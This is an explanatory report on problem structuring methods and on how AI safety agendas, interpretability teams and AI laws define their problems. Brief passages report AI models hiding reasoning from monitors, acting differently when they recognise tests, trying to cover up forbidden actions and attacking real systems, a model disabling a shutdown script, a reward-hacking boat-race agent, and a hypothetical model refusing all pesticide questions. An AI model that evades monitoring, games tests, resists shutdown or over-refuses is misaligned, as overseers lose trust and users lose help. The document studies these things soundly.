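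McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues (2018), in *Potential benefits of model use in group model building*, used a task of this kind about a struggling magazine, the *Saturday Evening Post*. They compared four conditions:

- Participants received only the minutes of a meeting.
- Participants drew a causal map themselves.
- Participants received a finished map.
- Participants received a finished map and had all the information from the start.

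Using a map did not change how much importance participants attached to the critical information, how well they understood the structure of the problem, or how confident they were in their decisions. Among those who drew a map, however, these three measures tended to rise and fall together, so drawing may help people judge how well they understand a problem.

*Potential benefits of using a causal loop diagram in group model building*, a conference version of the study, reports that the 93 participants were business students who worked alone and imagined that they belonged to a group. The experiment therefore could not detect any benefit from discussing a map, which many facilitators consider the main purpose of having one. With an average of 23 people in each condition, it could also have missed a small benefit. It did test the simpler claim that drawing or reading a map helps a person understand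 a system, but the results did not support it.

Participants who received a finished causal map from the researchers did no better than those who had only the minutes. Language models can also turn interview transcripts into a causal map without a workshop. Given this result, a government would need more evidence before paying for maps that nobody in the group drew.

In an earlier experiment, *Is Group Model Building worthwhile?* (2009), McCardle-Keurentjes, Rouwette and colleagues put 130 students into 26 groups of five. In 13 groups, a facilitator helped the students build a causal map, while the other 13 held an ordinary meeting under a chairperson. The students played managers at the same magazine, each knowing the aims and concerns of one department, and each group had an hour to decide how to stop profits from falling. The researchers then ran the chosen policies through a simulation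 of the magazine.

The groups with maps did not choose better policies. Their average financial result was −523, against −527 for the groups that held ordinary meetings. Results varied so much between groups that these figures are consistent with a true difference of about 160 in either direction, so the experiment could have missed quite a large effect.

Participants also answered questions about their meetings. The researchers expected maps to improve every score and tested only for improvement, so they reported no significant effect. But the ordinary meetings scored higher on questions about whether the group had listened to everyone and reached a common understanding (20.5 against 18.1, on an adjusted scale). In a two-sided test, a difference this large would arise by chance only about 2% of the time. It may still be a fluke, since the researchers made several comparisons.

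Students with moderately experienced facilitators were more satisfied than those whose facilitators had little experience. But they were only slightly more satisfied than students in ordinary meetings, and their policies were no better. Only five people facilitated, so their personalities may explain the difference between the two kinds of facilitator just as well as their experience does.

McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues suggest that an hour may be too short for a group to learn a method and also use it. They also suggest that the case, which had one main feedback loop, may have been too difficult for participants, or so easy that they did not need a map. Testing whether the case was too difficult or too easy would require an experiment with several cases of different difficulty.

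Researchers have found more favourable results outside the laboratory, though by a different measure. For *Assessing the efficacy of group model building workshops in an applied setting*, Valcourt, Walters and colleagues (2020) interviewed people before several community workshops and compared their answers with the maps their groups later built. Participants came to agree more on which factors mattered and how those factors affected each other. Ordinary discussion might also have increased agreement, and people can agree on a mistaken map.

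### A shortened workshop in Rotterdam

An AI regulator short of time may want to know how much of a mapping project it can leave out. Gerrits and Vaandrager tried a shortened version in Rotterdam in 2013, which they describe in *Group Model Building in a Pressure Cooker* (2017). Seventeen of the city's strategy officials wanted to know how far they could cut spending on waste and cleaning before the cuts set off a downward spiral. There was time for only two workshops instead of the planned four.

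To save effort, the researchers let the officials gather the material for the first map themselves. They also accepted a group with similar jobs, but told them to interview a wide range of other people. Most of them interviewed close colleagues of about the same rank. One explained that "all the knowledge needed is already present in the organization". The officials' maps began to arrive four days before the second workshop, and most were poor.

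That workshop revealed that the officials cared more about making citizens take responsibility than about clean streets, and that they had written this solution into the project before they understood the problem. But when the researchers presented this finding at an extra session, hardly anyone took it up. The strategists said they had wanted a control panel for managing budget cuts across the whole city, and the project ended there.

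Gerrits and Vaandrager call this a field experiment and advise against both shortcuts. But they had no comparison group, and a full-length project might have failed too. The department was divided about the project from the start, and officials distrusted each other after repeated reorganisations. Other researchers have completed short projects successfully. The case gives a regulator some reason to include people from outside its own offices and save time elsewhere.

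### Structured debate

Experimenters have mostly studied two ways of organising an argument. Suppose the security agency proposes keeping the new testing office's tests secret. In devil's advocacy, someone attacks this plan without having to offer another. In dialectical inquiry, which led to strategic assumption surfacing and testing, people build a rival plan on opposite assumptions, and the two sides debate. Researchers often compare both with an "expert" approach. *Effects of Planning Aids and Presentation Media on Performance and Affective Responses* explains that in this approach managers base their decisions on analyses and proposals from their staff.

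In a 1990 meta-analysis of the early experiments, management researcher Charles Schwenk found that devil's advocacy produced better results than plain expert advice. He could not demonstrate any advantage for dialectical inquiry on relatively ill-structured tasks, though this does not prove it has none. These tasks matter most for problem structuring, and they are the ones for which supporters of dialectical inquiry had recommended it.

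Several other experiments favour devil's advocacy. In Valacich and Schwenk's *Devil's advocacy and dialectical inquiry effects* (1995), groups that used devil's advocacy considered more solutions to a case problem and chose a better one than groups that used dialectical inquiry or expert advice. In *Formalized Dissent and Cognitive Complexity in Group Processes and Performance*, Stone, Sivitanides and Magro gave 25 groups a complex, ill-structured planning task. The devil's advocacy groups produced better assumptions than the dialectical inquiry groups but took longer to finish their plans.

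Waddell, Roberto and Yoon (2013), in *Uncovering hidden profiles*, found that devil's advocacy also led to better decisions than free discussion in groups whose members held different information. However, members of the devil's advocacy groups felt more personal hostility, which could make a good decision harder to carry out. Waddell and colleagues recommend the technique only for teams already used to constructive criticism. Agencies that have to run a testing office together for years may not be used to it.

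Dialectical inquiry looks better when compared with seeking consensus. Schweiger and Sandberg (1989), in *The utilization of individual capabilities in group approaches to strategic decision-making*, note that in earlier studies, groups using either kind of debate made better decisions than groups seeking consensus. In their own data, both kinds of debate produced better recommendations than the average group member had produced alone. This is a modest standard, since a group could meet it by adopting its second-best member's proposal.

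A devil's advocate may not believe the criticism, and this seems to matter. *How to Make the Best Decisions* (*Spirituality & Health*, 2018) describes an experiment that compared sincere dissent with assigned dissent. Each participant considered a case about compensation and read comments that supposedly came from other people. Two of these people agreed with the participant that the payment should be low. In some conditions, a third argued for a high payment, either sincerely or because the experimenter had asked for a devil's advocate, and the arguments were the same in both cases.

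In one experiment, a devil's advocate mainly led participants to think of more support for their original view. Nemeth, Brown and Rogers (2001), in *Devil's advocate versus authentic dissent*, then measured the number and quality of solutions people produced. They tested three versions of the devil's advocate: one known to agree with the assigned position, one known to disagree with it, and one whose opinion was unknown. A sincere dissenter worked better than all three.

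Greitemeyer, Schulz-Hardt and Frey (2008), in *The effects of authentic and contrived dissent on escalation of commitment*, studied the tendency to keep investing in a losing course of action, which contributes to lock-in. They formed groups of three whose members had either similar or different preferences about how to divide money between two options, and gave some groups a devil's advocate. The tendency weakened in groups that had both different preferences and a devil's advocate. An official who invites six like-minded developers and asks one of them to object should therefore not expect this to weaken the tendency much.

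*Structured Conflict Approaches used in Strategic Decision Making* (Fjermestad, 2019) reviewed 52 studies from the previous fifty years and found that experiments favoured one kind of debate, devil's advocacy, while studies inside organisations supported another, dialectical inquiry. One possible explanation is that dialectical inquiry needs managers with real plans and long-held assumptions, which students reading a case do not have. Another is that consultants publish their successes. Fjermestad adds that leaders managed the process in the organisations but not in the experimental groups.

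### Whether laboratory results carry over

Defenders of problem structuring methods object that a laboratory lacks the conditions the methods were designed for. Students who play magazine managers lose nothing if the magazine fails, and they have no past conflicts with one another. Partly for this reason, Scott and colleagues want more research in applied settings. Gerrits and Vaandrager go further and argue that researchers can repeat an experiment only in a closed setting, which a real policy dispute never is.

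The objection is weakest for the research on objectives. The internship students were making a decision with real consequences, and they missed about as many objectives as the students who looked back on an old decision. But the research doesn't cover conflict between people, because each student decided alone.

Many early experiments on debate used a task in which people repeatedly predict a number from several imperfect clues. Schweiger and Finger (1984) found signs that the order in which participants received information affected the results, and questioned whether experimenters had properly implemented the two kinds of debate, dialectical inquiry and devil's advocacy. A prediction task also has no stakeholders for anyone to make assumptions about, which leaves dialectical inquiry few assumptions to challenge. Later experiments were more realistic. *Experiential Effects of Dialectical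 Inquiry, Devil's Advocacy and Consensus Approaches* (Schweiger, Sandberg and Rechner, 1989) studied middle managers who were advancing quickly, and Fjermestad cites it among the studies in which structured conflict improved groups' results.

Real conflict may make debate less useful, however. *The impact of strategic dissent on organizational outcomes* (2018), a meta-analysis of disagreement among managers about strategy, notes that four decades of research had produced inconsistent findings. It concludes that firms "have not yet generated value" from the variety of opinions among their top managers. Most of these managers were probably not using a structured method, so the finding is not direct evidence against devil's advocacy, but it casts doubt on the idea that higher stakes would have made the laboratory results more favourable.

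For causal maps, how strong the objection is depends on what the map is for. If it is meant to get hostile agencies to listen to each other, students who barely disagree are a poor test, and an hour is too short. But supporters also say that maps help people understand feedback, and that effect should appear in students too. Defenders who dismiss the experiments must also consider another explanation for the successes in the field. McCardle-Keurentjes and colleagues point out that a group may improve simply because it received special attention, whatever the method.

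Researchers could meet both sides' concerns by randomly assigning real decisions, such as regional plans for cutting hospital waits, to either a workshop or an ordinary meeting. The officials would then have real stakes and disagreements.

### Which parts have support

The evidence differs widely between the parts of a structuring workshop:

| Part | Evidence from these experiments |
|---|---|
| Listing objectives alone, then trying again with a target | People list many more; no evidence on whether they decide better |
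| Devil's advocacy | Better decisions in several experiments, sometimes with delay or hostility; sincere dissent works better |
| Dialectical inquiry | Better than seeking consensus; no demonstrated advantage over expert advice on ill-structured tasks |
| Causal maps | No benefit to understanding or decisions in the laboratory; more agreement in community workshops |
| Root definitions, option bars, robustness scores, boundary questions | Not tested |
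| Lists or maps drafted by a language model | Not tested |

The experiments also do not test the central claim of problem structuring, that it helps people find the right problem. The experimenters nearly always supplied the problem. They told the students that the magazine's profits were falling, or asked them to choose an internship, and nobody could score well by saying the question was wrong.

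An experimenter could test this claim by giving groups a misleading brief, such as the file on the Ohio agency's backlog of social security appeals with instructions to process claims faster. The file would also mention the loophole that had loosened the eligibility rules. Half of the groups would use a structuring method and half would hold an ordinary meeting. The experimenter would then count how many groups in each half asked why claims had increased.

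## How AI safety research agendas define their problems

Unlike the participants in those experiments, who were given a problem to solve, AI safety researchers mostly choose their own. Many publish a research agenda that lists the questions they will study and the reasons for studying them. An agenda implies a definition of the problem, even if the team never states it. For example, a team that spends a year making models refuse dangerous requests has assumed that misuse matters and that refusals reduce it.

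### Disputes over what AI safety covers

In *What Is AI Safety?*, the philosophers Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025) argue that any research aimed at preventing or reducing harm from AI systems is AI safety research. By this definition, work on biased hiring software belongs to the field as much as work on models that could help terrorists. They say that some researchers endorse this definition but that the field often uses one of two narrower ones. One covers only, or mainly, catastrophes caused by future systems. The other treats AI safety as a branch of safety engineering, whose practitioners identify a system's hazards, estimate how likely each is and recommend ways to reduce the risk.

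Harding and Kirk-Giannini's evidence that the field focuses on catastrophe comes mostly from how people describe it. A 2021 paper by researchers from Berkeley, Google and OpenAI defined machine learning safety "with emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks". The AI Alignment Forum, a website for safety researchers, says it exists foremost because powerful AI with the wrong goals may be the greatest risk civilisation has faced. These examples show that prominent people and organisations use a narrow definition, but not how common it is, because Harding and Kirk-Giannini did not count papers, jobs or grants.

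Another narrow definition comes from *AI Safety vs. AI Security* (2025), which limits safety to unintended harm where nobody is attacking or abusing the system. The choice of definition determines which of the three advisers' worries count as AI safety:

| Worry | Any harm from AI | Catastrophes from future AI | Safety engineering | Unintended harm only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Terrorists use a model to plan a biological attack | In | In | In, if researchers use engineering methods | Out |
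| Developers lose control of a future system | In | In | Tests are in; philosophical work on why AI might seek power is out | In |
| A welfare program wrongly refuses claims | In | Out | In, if researchers use engineering methods | In |

The civil-rights lawyer complained that automated systems turn people away and that those people cannot appeal. Even under the broad definition, a project to give claimants a right of appeal might fall outside AI safety, although the lawyer considers the lack of appeal half of the problem. This is because Harding and Kirk-Giannini treat justice for people harmed by AI, and the legitimacy of those who hold power over it, as largely separate from reducing harm.

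Harding and Kirk-Giannini give two reasons for preferring the broad definition. First, it explains why the field's research belongs together, since the same techniques often apply to small and large harms. For example, a language model produces hate speech and bomb-making instructions because both were in the text it learned from. Second, they expect a broad field to prevent more harm, because it would rank projects only by how much harm they are likely to prevent instead of excluding some in advance.

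One objection is that catastrophic risks would then receive less attention. Harding and Kirk-Giannini reply that these risks would lose only their automatic priority. If work on them prevented the most harm, it would still come first, though they suspect it would not. They assume that funders can compare the two kinds of work. A funder can count wrongly refused welfare claims but cannot count the victims of a disaster that has not happened, and may favour the work whose results are easier to measure. Reserving some money for work on catastrophic risks could then prevent more harm than an open competition, even though the rule looks arbitrary.

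Teams within one company can define their problems differently. Anthropic's web page *Alignment* describes a research team that works to understand the risks of AI models and keep future ones helpful, honest and harmless. Anthropic's *Societal Impacts* describes a team that studies how AI affects people, individually and collectively. The team described in Anthropic's *Frontier Red Team* tests the limits of what AI can do and analyses what this means for cybersecurity, national security and autonomous systems.

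Harding and Kirk-Giannini think AI companies should not have separate "ethics" and "safety" teams. But separate teams may just be dividing up the work, as the British Admiralty's departments did. The teams' different definitions of the problem matter when a change improves one team's measure and worsens another's. For instance, if a model refused every question about toxic chemicals, a team worried about weapons might approve, while a team studying the model's effect on users would hear from farmers who could no longer ask about pesticides.

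### Sorting and listing governance problems

Matthijs Maas, who had already distinguished problem-finding from problem-solving in work with Liu, sorted research on advanced AI governance into three types in a 2023 literature review. Problem-clarifying work studies how the technology may develop and what risks it poses. Option-finding work examines who could address these risks and what tools they have. Prescriptive work recommends particular policies.

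To address the theft of model weights, problem-clarifying researchers might study who would want to steal them and how. Option-finding researchers might list what developers, cloud companies and governments could each do about it, and prescriptive researchers might recommend a law requiring security inspections. Classifying research this way helps a funder notice if it is paying for many recommendations but little work on the underlying problem. It does not show whether researchers agree about the problem, because a prescriptive paper also contains a problem definition, often one taken from someone else.

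Another way to organise a field is to list its unsolved problems. A 2026 paper on open problems in frontier AI risk management lists them by stage of the process. Risk managers usually identify risks, estimate them, decide which are acceptable and reduce the rest. Listing problems by stage makes it easy to see which stage has the weakest methods. The list is most useful to people who already agree that companies will build frontier models and need to manage the risks, because the view that companies should stop building them doesn't fit easily into any stage.

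### Whether agendas drift towards easier problems

In December 2024, the researcher John Wentworth published a "postmortem" of his field, AI alignment, which tries to make AI systems pursue the goals people want. He compared most alignment researchers to the drunk who looks for his keys under a street lamp because the light is better there. In his account, new researchers meet a problem so hard that they do not know where to begin, and turn to one where they can make progress. Their results attract funding and newcomers, while those who stay with the hard problem have little to show and often leave. The field can drift in this way even if everyone in it is honest and works hard.

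The mechanism is plausible, and research on objectives supports it: people overlook many of their own aims, so they may not notice that they have dropped one. But even if most researchers work on tractable problems, that does not prove they have drifted, because they would do the same if tractable problems were the best place to start. To tell the two explanations apart, someone would have to check whether researchers' reasons for choosing a problem came before or after they found they could make progress on it.

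A year later, Wei Dai (2025), in *Legible vs. Illegible AI Safety Problems*, described a different danger, that work on legible problems can do harm by bringing forward the release of an AI system that still has illegible ones. A problem is legible if company leaders and policymakers can understand it. They are unlikely to allow a release until the legible problems seem solved, but they may release a system with illegible problems because they do not see them.

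Suppose a company will release a powerful system as soon as it has solved every problem its directors can see. Solving those will take four years, and solving a hidden one will take six, so the company will release the system two years too early. If more researchers work on the visible problems and solve them in three years, the release will be three years too early. If the new researchers instead explain the hidden problem to the directors, the company will wait six years. This is why Dai thinks that making an obscure problem easy to understand is almost as good as solving it.

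The replies questioned several steps of the argument. One commenter doubted that leaders would wait at all, noting that the Pentagon announced a $200 million contract with Elon Musk's xAI about a week after xAI's chatbot Grok called itself "MechaHitler". If the company in the example would release its system after four years regardless, solving the visible problems sooner would make the system safer without bringing the release forward.

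Events since then give this reply some support. Anthropic found that Claude Mythos 5.2 was much better than its earlier models at solving problems without writing down its reasoning, which makes it harder to monitor. OpenAI reported that GPT-6 Astra's written reasoning was a poorer guide than an earlier model's. Both companies understood the problem well enough to publish it, and released the models anyway. This is only modest evidence against Dai, because the companies may have judged that they could manage the problem in these models, and might still delay a release if a more serious problem remained unsolved.

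The same commenter asked for examples of illegible problems, and worried that the post would draw scarce researchers away from urgent work and into problems that others had neglected for good reason. Dai answered such requests with a second post, which listed all the AI safety problems Dai had tried to make more legible over the years. Some had become easier to understand, while the rest were still obscure to many important groups. Another commenter pointed out that legibility comes in degrees, so working on a half-understood problem may be the best way to explain it.

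Dai also recounts Paul Christiano's earlier counterargument that researchers may need to solve an easier problem to build the skills for a harder one. Learning to align today's models, for example, might prepare them to align models too capable for people to supervise. Researchers could help outsiders judge whether easier work is a step towards the harder problem or a distraction by stating in their agendas what they expect to learn from it, and by when.

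### Why Anthropic's interpretability team changed its aim

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside an AI model. In 2021, Anthropic researchers compared this to working out a program's readable source code from the version a computer runs. As testingthewaters (2026) recalls in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, they hoped such work would explain existing safety problems, uncover new ones and perhaps help people anticipate problems in future models.

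On 3 December 2026, Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, announced that Anthropic's team had largely changed course over the past year. It had aimed to understand a network's mechanisms fully by breaking the network into parts and describing how they interact. It now concentrates on work that is likely to help AI safety at once or within 6 to 18 months, and on studying what models think at several levels of detail. The change in its problem definition is roughly this:

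| | Earlier aim | Present aim |
|---|---|---|
| **What is wrong** | Nobody knows how a network produces its behaviour | Models misbehave, and overseers may not notice or know why |
| **Why it happens** | A network's workings look like a mass of numbers | Models do more of their reasoning without writing it down |
| **Who needs help** | Anyone who has to rely on present or future models | Mainly people who train, test and monitor current models |
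| **What counts as improvement** | A full account of the mechanisms | Investigators find the cause of an incident; a monitor catches hidden misbehaviour |

Lindsey gives several reasons. Results for Claude Mythos 5.2 and GPT-6 Astra suggest that reading what models write may become less useful for monitoring. AI systems had also attacked real computer systems and tried to cover up forbidden actions, so people needed to find out what the models had been "thinking" at the time. The old aim had also proved difficult, while translating a model's internal activity into text was going well. Anthropic already runs monitors based on such tools, but the team does not consider them reliable enough to be the main defence.

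*Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes one of these tools. The tool consists of two copies of a language model trained together. One turns the internal activity of the model under study into a written description, and the other tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. Leaving out something important makes the reconstruction worse, so the descriptions become more informative with training. Before Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6, the tool helped its researchers find cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not mention this in its output. The training does not directly reward descriptions for being true, so the researchers checked these cases with other methods.

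Neel Nanda and colleagues at Google DeepMind had made a similar change a year earlier. *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability* (2025) describes their move from trying to reverse-engineer whole networks to doing whatever work with models would best help powerful AI go well. They were disappointed with progress on the earlier aim and drew lessons in particular from their work on sparse autoencoders, a technique for splitting a model's activity into pieces that people can interpret.

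The team spent much of 2024 improving these autoencoders and judged them by how accurately they reproduced the model's activity using few components. In hindsight, nobody knew how small the error needed to be, so better scores did not show whether the technique was useful. The team learned more when it tested the autoencoders on a practical task. For example, it predicted that detectors built with them would work better on unfamiliar data, and this was mostly false.

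Google DeepMind's team took a more encouraging example from Lindsey's team at Anthropic. Claude Sonnet 4.5 had misbehaved in 0% of one set of safety tests, apparently because it recognised that they were tests. When Lindsey's team weakened this recognition by altering the model's internal activity, the rate of misbehaviour rose to about 8%. The best method was simple and used a single pair of contrasting prompts. It worked even though the researchers understood very little about the rest of the model.

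### Whether structuring could have foreseen the change

Suppose Anthropic's team had held a workshop on its assumptions in January 2025. That month, Sharkey, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Open Problems in Mechanistic Interpretability*, published a list of the field's unsolved problems, and both Lindsey and Nanda were among the contributors. The participants might have identified three assumptions behind the aim of full explanation:

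| Assumption | What a workshop could have found | What happened later |
|---|---|---|
| Researchers can break a network into parts that explain nearly everything it does | Some researchers had doubted this for years | Google DeepMind's team reported errors that showed no sign of going away |
| Partial explanations will not be enough | Nobody had tested this thoroughly | A partial understanding was enough to expose Sonnet 4.5's awareness of tests |
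| Overseers can rely on what models write until full explanations are ready | This might stop being true | Newer models can do more reasoning without writing it down |

The workshop participants could have made a contingency plan, such as moving half of the team to monitoring if models began to hide their reasoning. They could not have predicted the attacks on real systems, or how well translating internal activity into text would work. They could also have asked how the team would know that its research was succeeding, since soft systems methodology requires measures of success for each purpose. Asking this might have saved Google DeepMind's team several months of work on autoencoders, though a good research manager might have asked it without a workshop.

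An early workshop could also have led the team to give up too soon. In October 2026, Cammarata, who works at the start-up Goodfire, argued in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean* that fully explaining neural networks may be much easier than researchers had come to believe. Researchers had found artificial neurons that seemed to respond to unrelated things, including a famous one that responded to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. They concluded that networks pack unrelated ideas together, and developed autoencoders to separate them. Cammarata thinks they misread the evidence. In an early image model, almost none of the last layer's neurons were easy to interpret, but 99–100% were after ordinary improvements to the model's design, with the same size and training data.

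Cammarata presents this as a working hypothesis. testingthewaters finds the work interesting but notes that nobody outside the leading companies knows whether it applies to models whose designs are secret. According to The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman’s Eye*, OpenAI's chief executive took a particular interest in the work while his company discussed acquiring Goodfire or partnering with it. If Cammarata is right, the aim that two leading teams have largely put aside was achievable. The field can still pursue that aim because Goodfire defined the problem differently from those teams.

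### The argument for comparing agendas

The case for applying problem structuring methods to AI safety research has four steps:

1. Research agendas rest on different problem definitions.
2. Researchers and funders often fail to notice the differences.
3. A structured comparison would reveal them.
4. People who saw the differences would choose better work.

The disputes over scope are good evidence that definitions differ. Even if nearly everyone wants to prevent harm from AI, the agendas can only divide up the labour if they have some agreement about what the whole job is. A researcher who counts only catastrophes would spend the same budget differently from one who counts every harm, even if each admired the other's work.

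The differences may not stay hidden. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found the ones they describe in published mission statements, and both interpretability teams announced their changes publicly. Researchers also argue about their aims online, and a dispute beneath the Google DeepMind post shows how much such arguments can reveal and how long they take to reveal it.

Richard Ngo, a safety researcher who has worked at OpenAI and Google DeepMind, objected that planning research around its expected impact steers people away from the most important discoveries. Newton and Darwin could not have predicted how their theories would change the world. Ngo complained that much of the field now had a "marginalist" mindset and had stopped trying to solve the whole problem. Rohin Shah replied that many people believe marginalist work can greatly reduce the risk, and that most progress happens this way.

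Several comments later, Ngo said that "marginalist" had probably been the wrong word because it mixed up two complaints. The first was that some researchers had stopped trying to make models more aligned and mainly produced evidence to persuade politicians. The second was that others still tried, but as engineers looking for methods that work, whereas Ngo wanted more scientists looking for principles. Shah thought the underlying disagreement had been obvious from the start and that Ngo should have stated it.

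This exchange supports the claim that differences can stay hidden, since two experienced researchers needed several rounds to work out what they disagreed about. It also weakens the claim that researchers need a structured method, because these two managed without one. A facilitator who asked each of them for a root definition might have reached the same point in ten minutes, but nobody has tested this on research agendas. There is some encouraging evidence from another field, since officials in the Chicago project used a shared map and found that they had different ideas of how gangs and cartels were related. Comment threads also include only people who choose to write in them. Ulrich's boundary questions would at least make a group ask who is missing, such as people AI systems already turn away.

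The last step is the weakest, partly because a spread of competing definitions protects the field if one of them is wrong. Suppose there are three definitions of the problem, exactly one of them is right, and nobody knows which. Let *p* be the chance that the most popular definition is right. Let *a* be the chance that the whole field would solve the right problem if everyone worked on it, and *b* the chance that a third of the field would. If everyone adopts the most popular definition, the chance of success is *p* × *a*. If the field divides equally between the three, a third of it is certain to be working on the right problem, so the chance is *b*. Variety is therefore better if

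*b* > *p* × *a*.

With *p* at 50%, *a* at 60% and *b* at 40%, a shared definition gives a 30% chance of success and variety gives 40%. A workshop that led everyone to one definition would have to raise *p* to 67% to match the 40% from variety. The shared definition is better if small teams can achieve little, perhaps because the research needs expensive access to frontier models. If *b* were only 20%, for example, it would be better even with *p* still at 50%. In practice, more than one definition may describe a real problem, which strengthens the case for variety.

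Google DeepMind's team makes a similar point when it calls ambitious reverse-engineering "one bet among several" and says that this work should not stop. But nobody can tell how well the bets are spread without comparing them. Three agendas with different names may define the problem the same way, or may all assume that developers will cooperate with overseers. A funder that supports all three would then have much less protection than it thinks. Problem structuring methods can help because they do not require consensus. A funder could use them to find definitions that nobody is working on, while leaving each team free to keep its own.

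The other objection is that researchers find the problem by working on it. Someone wondered what Sonnet 4.5 would do if it thought it was talking to real users, and that question led Lindsey's team to find out how the model behaved when it no longer recognised the tests. In another project, researchers spent a month or two on the vague question "What is the Assistant?", meaning the character that a chatbot plays. They found a pattern of internal activity associated with this character, and only then asked whether strengthening it would make the model harder to manipulate. Nanda and colleagues doubt that the researchers would have made progress if they had started with a precise task.

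Looking closely at a model can also correct a mistaken problem definition. Google DeepMind's team investigated why Gemini sometimes disabled a script that would have shut it down before it had finished a set of maths problems. They found from its written reasoning that it was confused, because it could not both finish the problems and let itself be shut down. When they told it that shutdown came first, it always complied. Discussion among the researchers could not have replaced this test. An observer might have concluded from the original behaviour that Gemini wanted to survive, and a team that spent a year removing this supposed survival instinct would have committed an error of the third kind.

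This objection counts against demanding a finished definition before research begins, but it does not justify unlimited exploration. Google DeepMind's work on autoencoders was also exploratory, and it went on for months with little guidance about its value. The team now advises researchers to set a time limit on exploration in advance, then find a practical test of what they think they have learned. It aims for two weeks in its own work but expects the best length to vary between projects. It accepts that Lindsey's team can be more relaxed, because that team has good judgement and is often the first to look inside a new model, where there is usually something interesting to find.

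A funder could take account of both objections by asking each team for one page and comparing the pages once a year. Each team would state what it thinks is wrong, whom the problem affects, why it happens, and what result would change the team's mind. A team that is still exploring could leave some answers blank and give a date by which it expects to fill them in.

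## How AI laws and company safety rules define their problems

A legislature has to define a problem in words that companies can follow and courts can apply. It cannot revise that definition as easily as a research team can, and the wording may stay in force long after the technology has changed. Lawmakers therefore often regulate something that is easy to check instead of the danger itself.

### Governance misspecification

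A proxy is a term or number that stands in for what a rule is meant to achieve. *The governance misspecification problem* uses its title to describe cases in which a legal rule relies on a proxy that fails to serve the rule's purpose. The idea comes from AI research. In 2016, researchers at OpenAI wanted a program to win a boat-racing video game but rewarded it for scoring points, which was easier to set up. The program learned to score more by driving in circles, collecting bonuses and crashing into other boats, and it never finished the race.

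Treaties can fail in the same way. In 1967 the United States and the Soviet Union agreed not to place nuclear weapons in orbit around the Earth. It soon became clear that the Soviet Union planned a missile that would follow an orbital path but come down before completing a circuit, so it would never legally be "in orbit".

| | Boat race | Space treaty |
|---|---|---|
| What people wanted | Win the race | No nuclear attack from space |
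| What they wrote down | Score as many points as possible | No nuclear weapons in orbit |
| What they got | Circling and crashing | Missiles that come down before a full orbit |

A proxy can also cover too much. In 2011 Nevada passed the first American law on driverless cars, but the law defined them so broadly that it covered ordinary new cars with automatic collision avoidance. The legislature had to repeal the law and write another.

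An imperfect proxy may still be worth having. Some people drive safely at 60 miles an hour and others dangerously at 50, but a limit of 55 is much easier to obey and enforce than an order to drive safely.

Misspecification is different from an error of the third kind, which is addressing the wrong problem. The treaty's negotiators misspecified their rule. They knew what they wanted to prevent but chose the wrong words for it. If a legislature wrote a perfect test for biological weapons, the civil-rights lawyer would still say that the rule addressed the wrong problem. Problem structuring is mainly meant to prevent errors of the third kind. It may also help with misspecification, because a group that has agreed on a purpose can check a proxy against it.

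*The governance misspecification problem* recommends stating the purpose in the rule, so that courts can interpret the proxy in light of that purpose. It acknowledges there is little evidence on whether such clauses work. The clauses also require legislators to agree on a purpose. In Lindblom's example, American liberals and conservatives extended old-age insurance for opposite reasons, so they could not have written such a clause.

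### Thresholds that count computation

Governments want to know about dangerous models early. Nobody can test a model before it exists, but developers know roughly how much computation they plan to use to train it. Several rules therefore apply only to models whose training takes more than a set number of arithmetic operations. This limit is called a compute threshold.

| Rule | Threshold | What it triggers | Status |
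|---|---|---|---|
| US Executive Order 14110 (2023) | 10²⁶ operations, or 10²³ for models trained mainly on biological sequences | Reports to the government | President Trump revoked the order in January 2025 |
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ | A presumption that the model poses "systemic risk", which brings duties to assess and reduce that risk | The duties began to apply in August 2025 |
| California's SB 53 (2025) | 10²⁶ | Reports of serious safety incidents; the largest developers must also publish safety plans | Took effect in January 2026 |

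A common rule of thumb is that training a model takes about 6 × *N* × *D* operations, where *N* is the number of weights and *D* is the number of tokens (words or parts of words) in the training data. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020 with 175 billion weights and trained on 300 billion tokens, took about 3 × 10²³ operations. A model with 200 billion weights and 10 trillion tokens would take 1.2 × 10²⁵, which is above the EU's threshold and far below California's.

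Such a threshold loses accuracy as researchers find more efficient ways to train models. Let *R* be the number of operations that it now takes to train a model with some dangerous ability, *T* the threshold, and *h* the time in which efficiency gains halve the number required. After *t* years, a developer needs *R* × 2^(−*t*/*h*) operations. The rule starts to miss such models when

*t* = *h* × log₂(*R*/*T*).

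If the dangerous ability takes 8 × 10²⁶ operations today, the threshold is 10²⁶, and the number of operations needed halves every year, the rule will cover models with that ability for three years. If the number halves every eight months, the rule will cover them for two. Meanwhile, computation gets cheaper, so more developers of harmless models cross the threshold. The rule can therefore miss dangerous models while covering harmless ones. These changes can be fast. Between 2017 and 2021, the cost of training a model to sort a standard set of images with 93% accuracy fell from $1,000 to $5.

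The United States has had this problem before, with supercomputers. In 1991 it restricted exports of them, defining them as machines capable of more than 195 million theoretical operations a second. As ordinary computers improved, the government raised the limit six times between 1994 and 2000, finally to 85 billion. By then, buyers could link cheap computers into clusters that outperformed most supercomputers, so the limit no longer kept computing power from anyone. The government continued to use this type of limit until 2006.

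Supporters of compute thresholds can reply that a threshold only has to pick out the models that deserve a closer look. The EU AI Act allows for some mistakes. The European Commission can change the figure or designate a model below it as posing systemic risk, and the developer of a model above it can argue that the model poses none. *The governance misspecification problem* accepts that the American order almost certainly needed some proxy like this. But officials also have to update the figure in time. After the United States restricted exports of advanced chips to China in October 2022, Nvidia altered two of its chips to comply and sold the new versions there. The Commerce Department took a year to close the gap.

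Updating a compute threshold would not change the boundary judgement behind it. Such a threshold suits people who fear what the most capable models can do. No threshold for training computation could cover the Dutch welfare program Avola, because it does not learn from data.

### The EU AI Act

Three laws and one company policy show how early choices about a problem can turn out. For each, an analyst can ask what problem the drafters assumed, whether they chose the form of the solution before defining the problem, what happened, and what else could explain the result.

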